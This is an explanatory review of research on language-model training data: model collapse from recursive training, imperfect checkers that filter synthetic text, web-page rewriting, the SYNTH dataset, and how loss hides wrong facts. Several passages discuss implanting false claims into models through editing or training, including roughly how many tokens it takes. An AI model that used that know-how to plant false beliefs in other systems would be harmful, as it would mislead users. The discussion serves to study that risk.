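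Those results are fairly good for direct questions. But when Slocum and colleagues used a leading editing method to implant their false claims, it often changed one aspect of a claim and left the rest inconsistent. It also had little effect on indirect tasks like the code for the smart oven. If the same happens with true corrections, a model might give the right year for the bridge but still use the wrong one to calculate its age.

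A model that stops repeating a claim may still retain it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact after another. When the model could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, the statement of that fact still kept about 69% of the boost in probability it had gained from training. In those cases, the model mostly answered with the newest fact. The later facts did not correct the earlier ones, but an old error could plausibly persist in the same way after a correction.

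A model could, in principle, prefer whatever it learned last. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's internal activity contains a record of how recently it learned something, and that the model can use this record when asked. But developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so the last version a model reads may not be the most recently written.

None of these experiments trained a model on a wrong encyclopedia article and then on the corrected one. The correction would probably have little effect, because fixing a date changes one word in an article that may have a thousand. In *Layer of Truth*, the balance of true and false statements mattered, which suggests that a single corrected article would not do much to offset many uncorrected copies.

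### Small models and large ones

| Mark | Best result | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tag that other training text has shown to be reliable | The model learns slightly more from tagged text | about 7 billion parameters |
| Domain name before each document | The same test scores from a third less text | 8 billion |
| Identifier tied to individual facts | The model can often name its source | 7 billion |
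| Warning around a false document | Weaker belief in absurd claims only | 70 billion |

The successes all come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while warnings also failed in a model almost nine times as large. The Pythia results suggest that larger models may make better use of labels, but warnings don't seem to work in training just because a model can interpret them. Labels that group documents by how well someone has checked them look like the most promising to try next. Until someone tests these labels at full scale, developers should correct articles they know are wrong or leave them out of the training text, rather than rely on a label.

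## Training repeatedly on machine-written text

A model that learns an error from its training text can repeat it in the encyclopedia articles it writes. If another developer trains a model on those articles, that model can learn the error and add errors of its own. Researchers fear that training models repeatedly on the output of earlier models could cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety.

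### A bell curve fitted again and again

The simplest case uses numbers instead of text. Suppose the lengths of a country's bridges follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The mean and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, describe this curve completely. A program measures M bridges and fits a normal curve to their lengths. It then draws M imaginary lengths from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on.

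The usual method, maximum likelihood, measures the variance around the sample's own mean. That mean always lies a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate comes out slightly low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After k rounds,

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/M)ᵏ

With M = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With M = 10,000, about 99% is left.

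Falling variance affects rare cases most. At the start, about 1 bridge in 740 is more than three standard deviations longer than average. If the variance falls to 37% of its starting value and the mean stays the same, about 1 bridge in 3 million is that long.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in each single run still shrinks to zero when the estimate is corrected by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. The correction keeps the expected variance constant, but the expected value is an average over many runs, and a few runs with a very large variance keep that average from falling. For example, a variance that rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of where it started, even though the two changes average zero. With 100 samples, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after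 100 rounds with the correction, and about 13% without it.

Suresh and colleagues also treat a text as a bag of words. Each new text draws its words at random, using the frequencies in the previous text, so a word missing from one text can't appear in any later one. By their formula, the chance of surviving ten rounds is at least 16% for a word that appeared once in the original, 58% for one that appeared five times and 97% for one that appeared twenty times. Common words last a very long time, but a word that appeared once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. Language models do more than count words, but a fact that only one article states faces much the same risk.

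### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

In the paper that made model collapse famous, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the 64 tokens following each 64-token block, which produced a new dataset as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset and continued for nine generations.

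Fine-tuning on real Wikipedia articles lowered the model's perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Later generations, trained only on machine-written text, had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, perplexity rose only slightly. They also trained that version for ten passes instead of five, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

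Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. But the first model, trained only on real articles, had already described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". Perplexity was a poor measure of that kind of mistake.

Parts of the method made collapse more likely. The model generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so each generation's text was probably more predictable than the last. Penalizing repetition didn't solve the problem, and it doubled the perplexity compared with the original model. More importantly, each generation's text replaced most or all of the earlier text, whereas in practice older text such as Wikipedia remains available when a new model comes out.

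### Adding text instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old training text with adding to it. They pretrained small models (9 to 125 million parameters) on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a dataset of the same size for the next round. Models trained only on the newest stories got steadily worse at predicting the original ones, while later models trained on both old and new stories did as well as the first model or better. The second group had more text to train on, so the researchers also tried equally large collections of only new stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

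They explain the difference with a simpler model, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. If C is the error of the first model and n is the number of rounds,

error when data are replaced = C × n

error when data accumulate = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ C × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × C

When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data by then, so its random noise is divided by i and its squared error by i². After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times C in the first case and under 1.64 times C in the second.

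The proof assumes that the model can represent the true relationship exactly, that every batch has the same size and the same inputs, and that each batch adds fresh, independent noise. It also assumes that the original data stay in the collection permanently and that no new human data arrive after the first round, though the latter is more pessimistic than real life. The noise assumption fits encyclopedias worst, because independent noise partly cancels out as batches accumulate, but a mistake that one model repeats in many articles does not.

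A model can get worse even when its error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than models trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. An encyclopedia could similarly lose its coverage of obscure villages while its articles on capitals stayed fine.

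### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with pictures of faces, the error had doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that a catastrophic decline is unlikely but that models will lose some rare material, though they don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he and his colleagues do concede the loss of rare material, which matters most for reference works.

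Several results are less comforting.

- Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, show in a regression setting that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.
- Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, find that collapse is unavoidable on synthetic data alone. With a mixture, they estimate a maximum safe amount.
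- *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs cases in which collapse is rapid even though the data accumulate.

The most useful recent result for web text is in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026). The setup is again a normal curve, but each new batch mixes real and generated samples that nobody can tell apart, and all the data accumulate. With any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, the fitted curve eventually approaches the true one. This holds even if the share shrinks toward zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

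The error can shrink slowly when most of each batch is machine-made. If less than half is machine-made, halving the squared error of the mean requires about doubling the total number of rounds. If 90% is machine-made, the paper's setup implies multiplying the total by about 32.

Other papers describe the danger differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) takes the middle position that the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep and how the training set grows. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that without fresh information from the true source, estimates only get worse with each round.

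These results contradict each other less than their titles do. Developers already have old human-written Wikipedia snapshots and can keep training on them, so total collapse seems unlikely. But those snapshots don't contain new facts. If a bridge opens in 2027 and only language models write reference articles about it, developers would have to get the new information from the records and news reports that the models used.

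### When an imperfect checker helps

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They usually filter it first, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the filter has to be. In their setting, a model labels examples yes or no and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A checker then passes a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The correct labels that pass outnumber the wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

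p < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a model trained on the filtered labels becomes always right if p is below this breakdown point and always wrong if p is above it. The imaginary checker in the section on automated fact-checkers passed 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its breakdown point would be 83%, so a model could learn the right rule even if four in five labels were wrong before filtering. If the checker tended to make the same mistakes as the writer and passed 60% of false claims, the breakdown point would fall to 61%.

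This is much too optimistic for an encyclopedia. The labels in the theory follow a general rule, so a model can learn the rule from the majority and ignore the exceptions. Opening dates of bridges follow no such rule, so a model that has learned a thousand of them correctly still can't work out another. If the only article about a bridge gives the wrong year, the model learns that year.

The experiments show that filtering can recover good material from a weak model's output. Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix, and had it produce 50 candidate answers per problem. For 60.4% of the problems, at least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer, but the one the model ranked highest was that close for only 19.2%. A second model, trained on 10 million unfiltered answers from the first, did worse than the first. When a perfect checker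 filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

They also tried training on news summaries written by Llama 2. Selecting the summaries closest to human-written ones worked best. Selection by Llama 2 itself also helped, but selection by the stronger Llama 3 was about as useful as random selection. Gozel also found in coding tests that a stronger model can be a worse checker.

### Why results drift toward the checker's beliefs

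One round of filtering can help even if the checker is somewhat wrong. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a developer repeats the filtering many times, again using linear regression. The checker rejects any example too far from its own prediction. This removes some random noise, which is why the first rounds often improve the model. It also moves the average of the remaining examples toward the checker's estimate. The next model starts from that average, and the next round moves it toward the checker's estimate again.

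Suppose the true value of something is 100, the first model's estimate is 90, and the checker's is 104. Suppose each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model's estimate and the checker's.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 100.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 102.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 103.8 | 3.8 |

In this example with invented numbers, a developer who stopped after six rounds would call the method a success. After twenty rounds, the model is still better than at the start but has taken on most of the checker's error. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate ends at what they call the checker's "knowledge center". A stricter checker only makes the estimate reach that point faster. If the checker is badly wrong, the model ends up worse than it began.

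Experiments showed similar patterns. An image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of retraining when a checker kept the most realistic tenth of its output. Its score for distance from real images, where lower is better, reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. The best checker had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the improvement came indirectly from real data. With weaker checkers, the model stopped improving early or got worse. In a test with a small language model, filtered news summaries improved for several rounds and then leveled off.

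Filtering can narrow the text as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that repeated selection raises the score used for selection and eliminates variation in that score. A checker that is more likely to accept familiar claims would gradually remove unfamiliar ones, including true ones. If GPT-5.1 were the checker, the text would keep losing recent research, because GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected most references to recent papers.

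### Rewriting web pages

Some developers train on machine-written text because they expect it to help. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite noisy web pages in several styles, including one like Wikipedia's. They reported that pretraining on a mixture of original and rewritten pages was about three times as fast.

In the largest comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages as clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. It also wrote new "textbooks" from keywords and outlines. The researchers measured how badly each trained model predicted real text from many sources, a score called loss.

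| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | no clear improvement |
| One-third rewritten pages | the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast, with large amounts of text |
| Textbooks only | clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | worse |
| One-third textbooks | better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rewritten pages was usually about 30%. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small training runs and rose in larger ones. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote better training text than one with 3 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-like rewrites were consistently worse.

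The web pages were unfiltered, and rewriting a messy page also cleans it, so a developer who had already filtered the pages would probably gain less from rewriting them. High shares of synthetic text also seemed to hurt larger models more. Kang and colleagues trained each model only once on text from an existing model, so the study doesn't show what happens after several rounds.

Rewrites probably did better than textbooks because a rewritten page carries over information from an existing page, whereas most of a textbook's facts have to come from the writer's memory. In the theory's terms, only the rewrites keep bringing in information from outside the loop.

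### SYNTH and its selected articles

The French company Pleias released SYNTH, an open training set made almost entirely by language models, in November 2025. The language models expanded about 58,000 selected Wikipedia articles into nearly 80 million exercises, answers and other texts, or about 75 billion tokens. Pleias trained two small models on SYNTH from scratch, with 56 million and 321 million parameters, using fewer than 200 billion tokens. Pleias reported strong results for their size on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and questions that require combining facts.

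Basing machine-written text on articles that volunteers have worked on for years is a sensible way to keep it tied to sources. But if the texts are spread evenly, each article is the basis for about 1.3 million tokens, which may repeat its errors. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 1 and 5 million tokens to implant a false claim in a finished model. One wrong date would get much less exposure than that, because only some of the texts based on an article will repeat any particular sentence, but an error in the article's main point could come close to that range. Carefully checking 58,000 articles is feasible, and it would be far more useful here than in an ordinary snapshot.

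The selection also covers less than 1% of the English Wikipedia. Good scores on general tests don't show what a model trained this way knows about the rest.

### Test scores and single facts

Almost none of these experiments counted false statements. Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used children's stories that contain almost no facts, and the news experiments scored summaries by how many words they shared with human-written ones. Kang and colleagues measured only loss, and they list factual inaccuracy among the risks of synthetic text.

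Average loss is nearly blind to a wrong date. Suppose that a model gives the correct year in a 1,000-token article a probability of 1% instead of 90%. The loss on that token rises by

ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.5

and the average over the article rises by only 0.0045. If the average loss is about 3, that is 0.15%, well below the 0.41% error in Kang and colleagues' own forecasts of loss. A model could get one date wrong in every article and still look almost as good.

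The mistakes may not look wrong to a reader either. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes how a model that has written one false detail has to continue from it, and so produces a coherent but false story. Its example is a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling, shown over six rounds of training.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model for which synthetic text made up about 40% of pretraining. Phi-4 scored 84.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 79.9% for a Qwen model of about the same size. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0% and the Qwen model 5.4%. Microsoft had also trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, which lowers its SimpleQA score, so the synthetic text may not be the cause of the gap.
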